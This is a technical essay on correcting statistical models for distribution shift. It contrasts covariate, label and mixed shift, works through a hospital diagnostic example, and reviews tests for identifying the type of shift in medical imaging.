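# Choosing a correction for distribution shift when the type of shift may be misdiagnosed

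## Types of distribution shift and the corrections made for them

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to train a statistical model and the data to which it is later applied. Most such models come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm uses cases with known answers to fit a rule that predicts the answer for new ones. Each case has inputs x, also called covariates or features, and a label y. For a diagnostic model, the inputs might be a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and the label is whether the patient has the disease. The source distribution, p_s(x, y), describes how inputs and labels occur together in the training population, and the target distribution, p_t(x, y), describes how they occur together in the population where the model will be used. There are several standard corrections for a difference between the two, each valid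 only if a particular part of the distribution has stayed the same.

Suppose a second hospital adopts a diagnostic model from the first, and more of its patients test positive. The second hospital may admit different patients, such as older ones, while a patient with given findings is as likely to be ill as before. In that case, the model's probabilities are still right, provided they were right to begin with. Alternatively, the disease may have become more common, while the sick show the same range of findings as before. A patient with given findings is then more likely to be ill, and the model understates everyone's risk.

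*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor on chest X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. For months the model predicts pneumonia at about that rate, but in January the rate of positive predictions jumps to 5%. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is higher than 5%, because the model still relies on the old, low rate when an image is ambiguous. That inference assumes the jump reflects an outbreak. If the clinic had merely begun to receive patients with worse X-rays, they would have no reason to expect an undercount.

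Both interpretations may also be wrong. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that loses accuracy at a new hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the training data to match, but this barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

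### Which part of the distribution has changed

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

```
p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)
```

Here p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a case with those inputs. In the other factorization, p(y) is the frequency of each class (for a disease, its prevalence), and p(x|y) is how often each kind of input occurs within each class. Both equations hold for every distribution, but claiming that one of the factors is the same in source and target is an assumption.

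In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model developed on younger patients and then applied to older ones. The example fits only if age is among the inputs, or if age makes no difference to the risk once the other inputs are known.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, occurs when p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, illustrates it with a disease that is more prevalent in one place than in another. Sick people's typical temperatures and heart rates are the same in both places, and so are healthy people's.

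Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). Butler and colleagues give the example of clinicians replacing the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, which changed the definition from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. A patient with identical measurements could then receive a different label. Label shift also changes p(y|x). In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough can rise substantially. Under label shift, the whole change in p(y|x) follows from the new class frequencies by Bayes' rule, so it can be corrected with a few numbers, whereas the change caused by a new definition of sepsis cannot be derived from class frequencies.

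Mixed shift is any change that is neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. It includes concept shift with unchanged inputs and changes in several factors at once. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) thought that changes in both factors were rarer than the pure types and so hard that they treated them as impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues later wrote that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. Neither group supports its view with a count, but Butler and colleagues' view is more believable for medicine because they give clinical examples, such as referral patterns, equipment, staffing and coding rules that all differ between hospitals.

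Some mixed shifts have enough structure to analyse. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies those in which the ratio p_t(x, y)/p_s(x, y) is a function of the inputs times a function of the label. He shows that any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, a disease might spread through a town, and the hospital might then tighten its admission rules based on recorded symptoms. Another structured form is sparse joint shift (SJS), in which the joint distribution of the labels and a few features changes, but the distribution of the other features given those labels and features stays the same.

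Older papers define covariate shift in contradictory ways. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions and found that several authors require p(y|x) to stay the same, while one requires it to change. Their own definition of concept shift is narrower than the one above because it also requires the other factor, p(x) or p(y), to stay the same.

They also link the type of shift to the direction of cause and effect. In credit card fraud, they say, a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the inputs cause the label and covariate shift is the natural type. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so label shift is the natural type. This is a sensible first guess, but many diagnostic models combine inputs that affect the risk of disease, such as age, with inputs that result from the disease, such as fever. Butler and colleagues add that the same statistical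 pattern, such as a changed p(y|x), can come from an altered mechanism, an unrecorded common cause or selective record-keeping, and that these call for different remedies.

### Weighting source cases to stand in for the target

Someone who wants a model for the target would like to minimise its average loss there. Call the model f and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss on one case, for example 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The target risk R_t(f) is the expected loss under p_t. With sums standing for integrals where the inputs are continuous, three lines turn it into an average over the source:

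```
R_t(f) = Σ p_t(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)
       = Σ p_s(x, y) [p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y)] ℓ(f(x), y)
       = E_s[ w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) ],   where w(x, y) = p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y)
```

The ratio w is the importance weight. A source case that is three times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of three. Practitioners estimate w for each labelled source case and train the model to minimise the weighted average loss.

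The second line divides by p_s(x, y), so every combination of inputs and label that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Tasche calls this a rather strong assumption. If the first hospital never treated children, no weighting of its adult patients will represent a paediatric ward. Even where the condition holds, cases that are rare in the source can make the estimate unreliable. If patients over 80 make up 1% of the source and 20% of the target, each gets a weight of 20, and in a training set of 1,000 about ten people carry a fifth of the total weight. The weighted average is right in expectation but can be far off in any one sample. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a common compromise: raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

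The larger obstacle is that w involves the target's labels, which are usually missing. An assumption about the type of shift removes them. Under covariate shift p(y|x) is the same above and below the line and cancels:

```
w(x, y) = [p_t(x) p(y|x)] / [p_s(x) p(y|x)] = p_t(x) / p_s(x)
```

Under label shift p(x|y) cancels instead:

```
w(x, y) = [p_t(y) p(x|y)] / [p_s(y) p(x|y)] = p_t(y) / p_s(y)
```

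Covariate shift correction assumes that the weight depends only on the input, while label shift correction assumes that it depends only on the label. With two classes, both assumptions can hold for a real shift only if the input fully determines the label. To see why, suppose some kind of input occurs with both labels. If the weight depends only on the input, it is the same for both labels at that input. If it also depends only on the label, it must be the same everywhere. Weights average 1 over the source, so the weight is always 1 and nothing has shifted. Under a real shift, then, at most one of the two corrections rests on a true assumption if the classes overlap, as they do in nearly all diagnosis.

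Input weighting weights each source case by p_t(x)/p_s(x). It requires inputs from both populations but no target labels. The ratio is hard to estimate when there are many input variables. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing works poorly in that setting, as Chow notes. Statisticians have developed methods that estimate the ratio directly. One trains a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases. Its predicted odds that a case comes from the target, multiplied by the number of source cases over the number of target cases, estimate the weight.

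Under covariate shift, the correct p(y|x) is the same in both populations, so input weighting does not improve a model that already captures it everywhere. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to fit p(y|x) everywhere, because it makes the model fit best for the inputs most common among the target population's patients.

### Adjusting for new class frequencies

Prior adjustment is the correction for label shift, and it comes in two forms. One can retrain the model with the weights p_t(y)/p_s(y), of which there is only one per class. Or one can leave the model alone and rescale its output. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the rescaling from Bayes' rule. They write p(x|y) once in terms of the source and once in terms of the target, and set the two equal:

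```
p_s(y|x) p_s(x) / p_s(y) = p_t(y|x) p_t(x) / p_t(y)
```

Solving for p_t(y|x) leaves a factor p_s(x)/p_t(x) that is the same for every class. Nobody has to estimate it, because the probabilities must add up to 1:

```
p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x) [p_t(y) / p_s(y)]  /  Σ_k p_s(k|x) [p_t(k) / p_s(k)]
```

The sum runs over all classes k. With two classes, the formula is simplest in terms of odds, where the corrected odds of disease equal the model's odds multiplied by the target's prevalence odds and divided by the source's.

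The motivating example is a case-control study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A model fitted to such a study might give a patient an 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. In a population where 10% have the disease, the prevalence odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the patient's odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat this patient based on the unadjusted figure but not the adjusted one.

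Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class result under the same assumption, that nothing changes within the positive or negative subpopulation. He stressed that the result holds for true probabilities. If a model's probabilities are wrong on the source, the correction gives wrong probabilities for the target.

When the assumption holds, the correction can improve accuracy by a useful amount. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally frequent classes, then tested it on sets with other proportions. They drew the test cases class by class, so p(x|y) stayed the same. With one class at 10%, rescaling with the true frequencies raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 60%, the share was 90.0% with or without rescaling. Outside an experiment, the new frequencies may come from a disease registry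 or a survey. Where no such source exists, some methods estimate them from the model's predictions on unlabelled target cases.

At the second hospital, prior adjustment multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor. Input weighting leaves every patient's probability unchanged if the model was already correct. Otherwise, it improves the fit for the kinds of patient that are more common there than at the first hospital.

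### Penalising differences between populations

An invariance penalty changes the training objective rather than the case weights or the model's output. The model turns its inputs x into a representation z = g(x), typically the values in an inner layer of a neural network, and predicts the label y from z. Training minimizes the prediction error on labelled source cases plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the distributions of z in source and target. In a domain-adversarial network, which Chow describes, a second output predicts from z which population a case came from, and training pushes g towards representations that make this prediction inaccurate. The objective must include the prediction error on y because a constant z would match the populations perfectly but carry no information about the label. A model trained this way transfers only if p(y|z) is also the same in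 both populations, which the penalty does not ensure. Other versions match p(z|y) class by class, which corresponds to the assumption of generalized label shift (GLS).

### What each correction takes for granted

All the corrections below need labelled source cases, or a model already trained on them. "Inputs" means unlabelled cases.

| Correction | What must stay fixed between source and target | What it needs from the target |
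|---|---|---|
| None | The joint distribution of inputs and label; for a model that captures the label's probabilities correctly at every input, those probabilities alone | Nothing |
| Input weighting | The distribution of the label given the inputs | Inputs, covering only kinds of case that also occur in the source |
| Prior adjustment by reweighted training | The distribution of the inputs within each class | Class frequencies, known or estimated from inputs; every target class must occur in the source |
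| Prior adjustment by rescaled output | The distribution of the inputs within each class | The same class frequencies; the model's source probabilities must also be accurate |
| Invariance penalty without conditioning on the label | The distribution of the label given the representation z, once training has matched the distribution of z | Inputs |
| Invariance penalty conditioned on the label | The distribution of z within each class | Inputs with labels, or with guesses at the labels |

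## Why unlabelled data cannot decide between the corrections

Suppose the first hospital's model has only one input, a test that is either positive or negative. At that hospital, 20% of patients are ill, and the test is positive in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, 160 of the 200 who are ill test positive, and so do 160 of the 800 who are healthy. So 320 patients test positive, half of whom are ill, and 680 test negative, of whom 40 are ill. A model trained on enough of these patients gives a risk of 0.50 after a positive test and 0.059 after a negative one.

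At the second hospital, 50% of patients test positive instead of 32%. Nobody there has established who is ill, so the target data consist of test results without labels. We assume there are enough results to ignore sampling error and treat the 50% as exact.

### Three explanations of the same test results

If this is covariate shift, a patient with a given result is as likely to be ill as before. The new prevalence is then the average of the old risks over the new test results, a formula that Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, derives from the law of total probability:

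```
p_t(ill) = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.0588 = 0.279
```

If it is label shift, the test is still positive in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and only the prevalence is unknown. Lipton and colleagues find it by writing the rate of positive predictions as a mixture of the rates within each class:

```
0.50 = 0.80 × p_t(ill) + 0.20 × (1 − p_t(ill)),   so   p_t(ill) = 0.50
```

The prevalence odds have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so prior adjustment multiplies every patient's odds by four. The risk after a positive test rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and the risk after a negative test rises from 0.059 to 0.20.

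A third possibility is a mixed shift. Perhaps another infection, common around the second hospital, also triggers the test. More healthy people would then test positive, and the risk after a positive result might fall to 0.30 while the risk after a negative one stays at 0.059. Only 17.9% of patients would be ill, a smaller share than at the first hospital, even though many more people test positive.

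| Patients per 1,000 | Positive and ill | Positive and healthy | Negative and ill | Negative and healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 160 | 160 | 40 | 640 |
| Target under covariate shift | 250 | 250 | 29 | 471 |
| Target under label shift | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Target under the mixed shift | 150 | 350 | 29 | 471 |

The second hospital can observe only that 500 patients test positive and 500 test negative, and all three target rows add up to those totals. So it cannot tell whether the test has become less accurate. If positives are called ill and negatives healthy, the test is right for 80% of patients at the first hospital. At the second, it is right for 72% under covariate shift and 80% under label shift.

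### What the wrong correction costs

The Brier score measures the quality of predicted probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, so lower is better. For patients whose true risk is q and whose predicted risk is r, the expected score is

```
q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²
```

The first term on the right remains even if the prediction is perfect. The second is the excess that a wrong prediction adds. Half the target patients test positive and half negative, so the excess for the whole hospital is the plain average of two squared errors. For example, using prior adjustment when the shift is actually covariate shift gives an excess of (0.30² + 0.141²)/2, or 0.055.

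| True shift, with the risks after a positive and a negative test | No correction | Input weighting | Prior adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (0.50 and 0.059) | 0 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Label shift (0.80 and 0.20) | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Mixed shift (0.30 and 0.059) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.135 |

The unavoidable part of the score is about 0.15 under covariate shift and 0.16 under label shift, so an excess of 0.055 worsens the score by roughly a third. Under the mixed shift, prior adjustment roughly doubles the score. It raises the predicted risk after a positive test from 0.50 to 0.80, when the true risk has fallen to 0.30. Making no correction leaves the prediction at 0.50, which is also wrong but much closer to the true risk.

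How much the wrong correction harms decisions depends on the risk threshold for treatment. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 10%. With the original model, they treat only the patients who test positive. Prior adjustment raises the risk after a negative test to 20%, so they treat everyone. If the shift is actually covariate shift, the hospital treats all 500 patients who tested negative, of whom 471 are healthy and 29 are ill.

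The opposite mistake, making no correction under label shift, is worse in this case. A threshold of 10% implies that leaving an ill patient untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. On that scale, prior adjustment under covariate shift does net harm equal to a little over 200 needless treatments per 1,000 patients, after allowing for the ill patients it reaches. Making no correction under label shift leaves 100 ill patients untreated and spares 400 healthy ones, for net harm equal to 500 needless treatments. The two mistakes have the same Brier score, but the second does more than twice as much harm. A hospital that cannot tell the two shifts apart might reasonably lean towards treating because of the harm of a missed case, but that reason has no bearing on which shift is more likely.

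Averaging the two corrections limits the error only if the shift is purely covariate shift or purely label shift. The averaged predictions, 0.65 and 0.129, have an excess of 0.014 in either case, a quarter of the excess from choosing the wrong correction. Under the mixed shift, their excess is 0.064, three times that of leaving the model alone.

### Any target risks fit the same inputs

The three explanations are a small selection. Let the target risks be a after a positive test and b after a negative one. Whatever a and b are, 50% of patients test positive. The prevalence is (a + b)/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the unlabelled results do not even set limits to it. The same holds for inputs of any kind, because the probabilities of the labels at each input add up to 1:

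```
Σ_y p_t(x) p_t(y|x) = p_t(x)   for every choice of p_t(y|x)
```

Unlabelled target cases provide p_t(x) and labelled source cases provide p_s(x, y), but neither provides p_t(y|x). Anyone who wants a single answer therefore has to assume a link between the two populations. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) describes the label as not identifiable on the target if two hypotheses agree with the available data and the stated assumptions but predict differently there.

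An unchanged input distribution does not show that performance is unchanged. If 32% of the second hospital's patients had tested positive, as at the first, a and b could still take any values. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that an analyst who saw identical inputs would naturally estimate that performance had not changed, and that this estimate could be arbitrarily bad.

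The problem remains when the input is richer than a binary test. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give an example with a continuous measurement. Each class has a bell-shaped distribution in the source, and the target inputs are a mixture of the same two distributions in new proportions. Label shift explains this change perfectly, but so does covariate shift, with a different p_t(y|x) and, for most classifiers, a different error rate. Garg and colleagues claim that the error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. Their proof misses some exceptions because of a sign error, such as a cut-off midway between the centres of the two distributions when the source classes are equally common. The example still shows that knowing the input distribution exactly does not rule out either explanation.

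They also prove that estimating a model's accuracy on the target is no easier than finding the right predictions. Without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable exactly when p_t(y|x) is. The proof takes two candidates for p_t(y|x) and builds a classifier that predicts "healthy" wherever the first gives the higher risk and "ill" wherever it gives the lower one. That classifier must make more errors under the first candidate. In the hospital example, label shift implies a higher risk than covariate shift after either result, so the classifier predicts "healthy" for everyone. It is wrong for 50% of patients under label shift and 27.9% under covariate shift. A hospital therefore cannot settle the choice by trying each correction and keeping the one with the best accuracy estimated from unlabelled cases, because that estimate already depends on an assumption about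 the shift.

Statisticians have a closely related result about missing data, developed for surveys and clinical trials. It applies here if we pool the records of both hospitals and treat the second hospital's labels as missing. Under covariate shift the labels are "missing at random", because among patients with the same test result, those with and without a recorded label are equally likely to be ill. Under label shift they are "missing not at random", because even among patients with the same result, whether a label is missing is related to illness. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that for any fitted "not at random" model there is an "at random" model that fits the observed data equally well and generally predicts different values for the missing data. A label shift model that fits the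 target inputs well is therefore no evidence against covariate shift, although one that fits badly can be ruled out.

More data of the same kind would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction sets, which list every label a model rates as plausible and must include the true one for a required share of each class. It shows that even with unlimited labelled source cases and unlimited unlabelled target cases, no method can always meet this requirement without listing unnecessary labels. The proof compares two target populations with identical inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only among inputs where the model recognises it easily. In the other, it also occurs among inputs where the model gives it a poor score. A method without target labels behaves identically in both populations,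 so if it includes the class often enough in the second, it must list labels needlessly in the first.

The hospital example has the same structure. Suppose the list must include "ill" for at least 85% of ill patients. Under covariate shift, 89% of ill patients test positive, so listing "ill" after every positive test is enough. Under label shift, only 80% test positive, so the hospital must also list "ill" for at least a quarter of those who test negative. Without labels, the hospital can meet the requirement under both shifts only by adding these entries, which are unnecessary under covariate shift. Diagnosing a few dozen patients who tested positive would usually be enough to tell a risk of 0.50 from one of 0.80.

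Correction without target labels is still possible under some assumptions about the shift. Han and colleagues stress that their result concerns unrestricted shift, and that assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift work by reducing the set of target populations that fit the data. In the hospital example, each of these two assumptions reduces the square of possible pairs (a, b) to a single point. Weaker assumptions, such as sparse joint shift under the conditions Chen and colleagues give, can sometimes do the same.

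The assumption has to be justified some other way, such as by knowing how the hospitals admit patients or how the test works. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares this to estimating a treatment's effect from observational records, where researchers must assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. The records cannot confirm this, just as unlabelled target cases generally cannot confirm the assumptions behind a correction.

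Correctly assuming covariate shift is not enough to predict outcomes for inputs that never occur in the source, such as the children whom the first hospital never treated. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove more generally that covariate shift alone does not guarantee successful learning. The two input distributions must also be similar, among other conditions.

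### Why input weighting looks harmless here

In the table of costs, input weighting always does exactly as well as no correction, because the tiny model estimates the risk separately for each test result and the weights cancel. Input weighting counts each positive source case 0.50/0.32 = 1.56 times and each negative one 0.50/0.68 = 0.74 times. The 160 ill and 160 healthy patients who tested positive become 250 and 250, so half of them are still ill. The proportion of ill patients among those who tested negative does not change either.

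Most models are less flexible. An extreme example is a model that must give every patient the same risk. It predicts 20% when trained on unweighted source cases and 27.9% with input weighting. Under covariate shift, 27.9% is the best prediction it can make. If the shift is mixed instead, 17.9% of patients are ill, and weighting moves the prediction further from that figure. Ben David and colleagues show that this dilemma is general and that there are pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

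Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show that even very flexible models can need the weights under true covariate shift. They analyse kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple linear models and very flexible ones. If the true function lies outside the model class, for instance because it has a jump and the model assumes a smooth relationship, the weighted and unweighted answers can differ however much data there is.

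When the model class does contain the true model, weighting can waste data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, ordinary unweighted fitting finds the best predictor for the target and needs fewer cases than weighted fitting.

Laboratories often obtain a positive or negative result by applying a cut-off to a continuous measurement, and covariate shift can hold for the measurement but fail for the result. Suppose the risk of illness at each exact value is the same in both hospitals, but the second hospital's patients have higher values. Its patients above the cut-off are then further above it, on average, than those at the first hospital, and a larger share of them are ill.

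Tasche demonstrates this with a measurement that averages 0 in the healthy and 1.5 in the ill, in a source population where 30% are ill. He raises the average in the target to 2.5, keeps the risk of illness at each value fixed, and then estimates the prevalence from positive and negative results alone, as in the first formula above. The estimates are wrong wherever he puts the cut-off. This error does not arise under label shift, because the ill and the healthy each keep their distribution of measurements and therefore their rates of positive results at any cut-off.

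## Testing which type of shift has occurred

Asking how two hospitals differ takes little effort, and comparing their unlabelled data takes only some computing. Finding out which of the new patients are ill takes time and money. It makes sense to gather the evidence in that order, because the first two steps can rule out a correction before anyone pays for labels and can show which patients are most worth diagnosing.

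### The direction of cause and effect

People often start from the rule that inputs causing the label suggest covariate shift, while inputs resulting from it suggest label shift. Lipton and colleagues credit this idea to Schölkopf and colleagues (2012). The reasoning is that a cause can become more or less common without any change in how it produces its effects. If a model predicts influenza from fever, an epidemic should change p(y) but not p(x|y), because influenza produces fever in the same way during an epidemic as at other times. If a model predicts lung cancer from smoking history, p(x) should differ between a town with many smokers and a town with few, but p(y|x) should not, because twenty years of smoking carries the same risk in both.

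The rule is a guess because it assumes that only the frequency of the cause has changed. Weight loss is an effect of lung cancer, so the rule suggests label shift for a model that detects cancer from weight loss. But suppose, as in an example from Butler and colleagues, that a health service widens screening to more age groups and to people who have never smoked. Doctors then diagnose some patients earlier, before they have lost much weight, and the distribution of weight loss among diagnosed patients changes.

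Lipton and colleagues warn that neither type of shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the label. Suppose older people are more likely to be ill and, when healthy, more likely to test positive, but the model has no record of age. If the second hospital's patients are older, p(y|x) and p(x|y) will usually both change, even though the illness rate and the test's error rates at each age are the same at both hospitals.

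Knowing how patients enter each population is more useful than knowing the direction of cause and effect. If the second hospital selects patients purely on findings that the model also receives as inputs, p(y|x) stays the same, which makes this covariate shift. If researchers instead recruit fixed numbers of ill and healthy people at random from each group, p(x|y) stays the same and the shift is label shift. Different equipment or a different definition of the disease casts doubt on both conclusions. The conclusions still rest on assumptions, but hospital staff can check these against admission rules and equipment records.

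### What unlabelled inputs can rule out

Label shift restricts what the target inputs can look like. If the ill and the healthy keep their own distributions of inputs, the target population must be a mixture of the two:

```
p_t(x) = π p_s(x|ill) + (1 − π) p_s(x|healthy)   for some π between 0 and 1
```

In the hospital example, the test is positive in 20% of the healthy and 80% of the ill. Under label shift, the second hospital's positive rate would be between 20% (if nobody were ill) and 80% (if everybody were). A rate outside that range by more than sampling error could explain rules out label shift. A rate of 85%, for example, would be only 1.25 standard errors above 80% in a sample of 100 patients, which could easily be chance, but almost four standard errors above it in a sample of 1,000. The observed rate of 50% is well inside the range, so label shift remains possible.

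Covariate shift, unlike label shift, allows p(x) to change in any way, so unlabelled inputs can refute label shift but never covariate shift. Refuting label shift does not establish covariate shift, because the shift may be mixed.

A single yes-or-no input provides only a weak check for label shift, since almost any positive rate fits some prevalence. More detailed inputs make the check stricter. Suppose the laboratory distinguishes weak from strong positives, and that at the first hospital 30% of the ill and 15% of the healthy test weakly positive. Under label shift, between 15% and 30% of patients at the second hospital must test weakly positive, whatever the prevalence. If 35% of patients there test weakly positive and 15% strongly positive, the total is still 50%, but the hospital can rule out label shift. Another infection that triggers weak positives could produce this pattern.

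Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, developed a test of this kind for a continuous score g(x), such as a model's predicted risk. Let F be a cumulative distribution, which gives the share of patients with a score at or below each value. The test statistic is the distance between the target scores and the best-fitting mixture:

```
T = min over π of  d( π F_s(g|ill) + (1 − π) F_s(g|healthy),  F_t(g) )
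```

The distance d can be the largest vertical gap between the two curves. To find out how large T gets by chance, Vaz and colleagues estimate the target prevalence and fit a smooth distribution to the scores in each class. They use these to draw artificial source and target samples in which the assumption holds by construction, and compute T for each artificial data set. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the observed T. The published algorithm reverses this inequality, which would give the worst fits the highest p-values.

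The test uses only the score, so it can miss other changes in the inputs. That does no harm if the hospital only wants to rescale the score. If the score was accurate in the source and keeps its distribution within each class, Bayes' rule gives the correct average risk for target patients with a given score.

A more serious problem is that a mixture can fit even when the label shift assumption is false. In one simulation by Vaz and colleagues, source scores average 0 in the healthy and 2 in the ill, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In the target, 60% of patients are ill and their scores still average 2, but the average among the healthy varies. If it stays at 0, the assumption holds, and the test rejects it about 5% of the time, as intended. If it rises to 2, all target patients have the same score distribution as the ill patients in the source, so a mixture with a prevalence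 of 100% fits perfectly. A hospital that accepted this result would raise every patient's estimated risk to 100%, although 40% are healthy.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a related check for inputs with many variables. They weight the source cases by the estimated class ratios p_t(y)/p_s(y), then compare the weighted source inputs with the target inputs using a kernel, which measures similarity between cases. If label shift is a good approximation, the remaining difference should be about what sampling error would produce. This check can cover more aspects of the inputs than a test on one score, but it will also miss a violation of label shift when the weighted source inputs still closely match the target inputs.

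### Changes in the model's predictions

Lipton and colleagues introduced black-box shift detection, which compares how often the model predicts each label in source and target. It works with any classifier and avoids comparing thousands of input variables directly. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they removed some of the 5s from the source data, then applied a standard two-sample test to the model's outputs. When they removed half of the 5s, this test detected the change more often than a kernel test on the images themselves, and it did better still when they trained the model for longer.

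They prove that under label shift, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of predicted labels have changed, provided that every target class occurs in the source and the model's confusion matrix is invertible. A confusion matrix records how often the model predicts each label for each true class, and it is invertible if no class's pattern of predictions is a weighted combination of the others'. In the hospital example, if these conditions hold, a rise in positive results from 32% to 50% would mean that a larger share of patients is ill.

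That conclusion depends on assuming label shift. Without the assumption, a change in predictions shows only that the inputs have changed, and all three explanations of the hospital's results involve the same change in inputs. Vaz and colleagues also distinguish black-box detection, which assumes label shift and tests whether the prevalence is different, from their own test, which checks whether that assumption fits the data.

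Lipton and colleagues recommend correcting a model only when the test finds a shift, because an unnecessary correction might damage it. This protects against reacting to noise but not against correcting for the wrong type of shift. They also describe their method as one of the first things to try even if label shift does not hold. That advice calls for caution because, under the mixed shift in the hospital example, prior adjustment was much worse than leaving the model alone.

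The same limitation applies to routine monitoring. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines monitoring without labels as comparing current inputs or model outputs with earlier ones and reporting a shift when the difference exceeds a threshold. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but it gives no reason to choose prior adjustment over input weighting.

### Naming the shift in medical images

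The most ambitious attempt to identify the type of shift without labels is *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), later published in the proceedings of MICCAI 2025, a conference on medical image computing. They used models that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays (the RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest datasets), breast density from mammograms (EMBED), and diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs (a set they assembled from three public sources).

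They created prevalence shifts by resampling the test images to change the class frequencies. They created what they call covariate shifts by changing the proportion of women, the mix of scanners, or the share of images from each retinal data set. They also combined the two types of shift. For each setting, they drew 200 random test sets and counted how often a method gave the right answer.

They first compared ways to detect a shift of any type. The output-based detector compares the distributions of the model's predicted probabilities, as in black-box shift detection. The feature-based detector uses a neural network called an encoder to summarize each image as a set of numbers, then compares the distributions of these summaries. The best encoders came from self-supervised training, which uses images without labels. Such encoders retain details that are irrelevant to the diagnosis but may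 reveal a different scanner or patient group.

Feature-based and output-based detectors each missed shifts that the other type found. With 1,000 test images, the feature-based detectors found fewer than half of the prevalence shifts on average. The output-based detector found fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women in the chest X-rays, no better than its false alarm rate. With 250 mammography examinations, it found about 25% of the scanner changes, while the feature-based detectors found at least 80%, except for one that used a network with random weights. A combined detector, which corrects for running several tests at once, found more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift with 1,000 images.

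After detecting a shift, the full pipeline estimates the target prevalence using a method that assumes label shift. It resamples the source images to match this prevalence and compares the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, the pipeline classifies the change as a prevalence shift. If the difference remains significant, it compares the model's outputs. It classifies the change as a mixed shift if the outputs differed significantly before the resampling but no longer do, and as a covariate shift otherwise.

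| Shift created in the experiment | Size of each test set | Average share identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, all collections | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence, all collections | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or data source, all collections that had this shift | 500 images, or 250 mammogram examinations | 89% |
| Proportion of women and prevalence, RSNA Pneumonia | 1,000 images | 97% |
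| Proportion of women and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 images | 75% |
| Scanner and prevalence, PadChest | 1,000 images | 77% |
| Scanner and prevalence, EMBED | 1,000 images | 79% |
| Data source and prevalence, retinal photographs | 1,000 images | 100% |

These results are impressive for a method without target labels, but the pipeline only had to choose among the types of shift in the experiment. It has no category for concept shift. If the second hospital adopted a new definition of pneumonia and its X-rays stayed the same, the pipeline would find no shift.

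Roschewitz and colleagues use a broader category of covariate shift than the one that justifies input weighting. A difference that remains after matching the prevalence is evidence that p(x|y) has changed, so it counts against label shift. But it does not show that p(y|x) has stayed the same, which input weighting requires. For a change of scanner, they appropriately mention other remedies, including making the images look alike and retraining the model.

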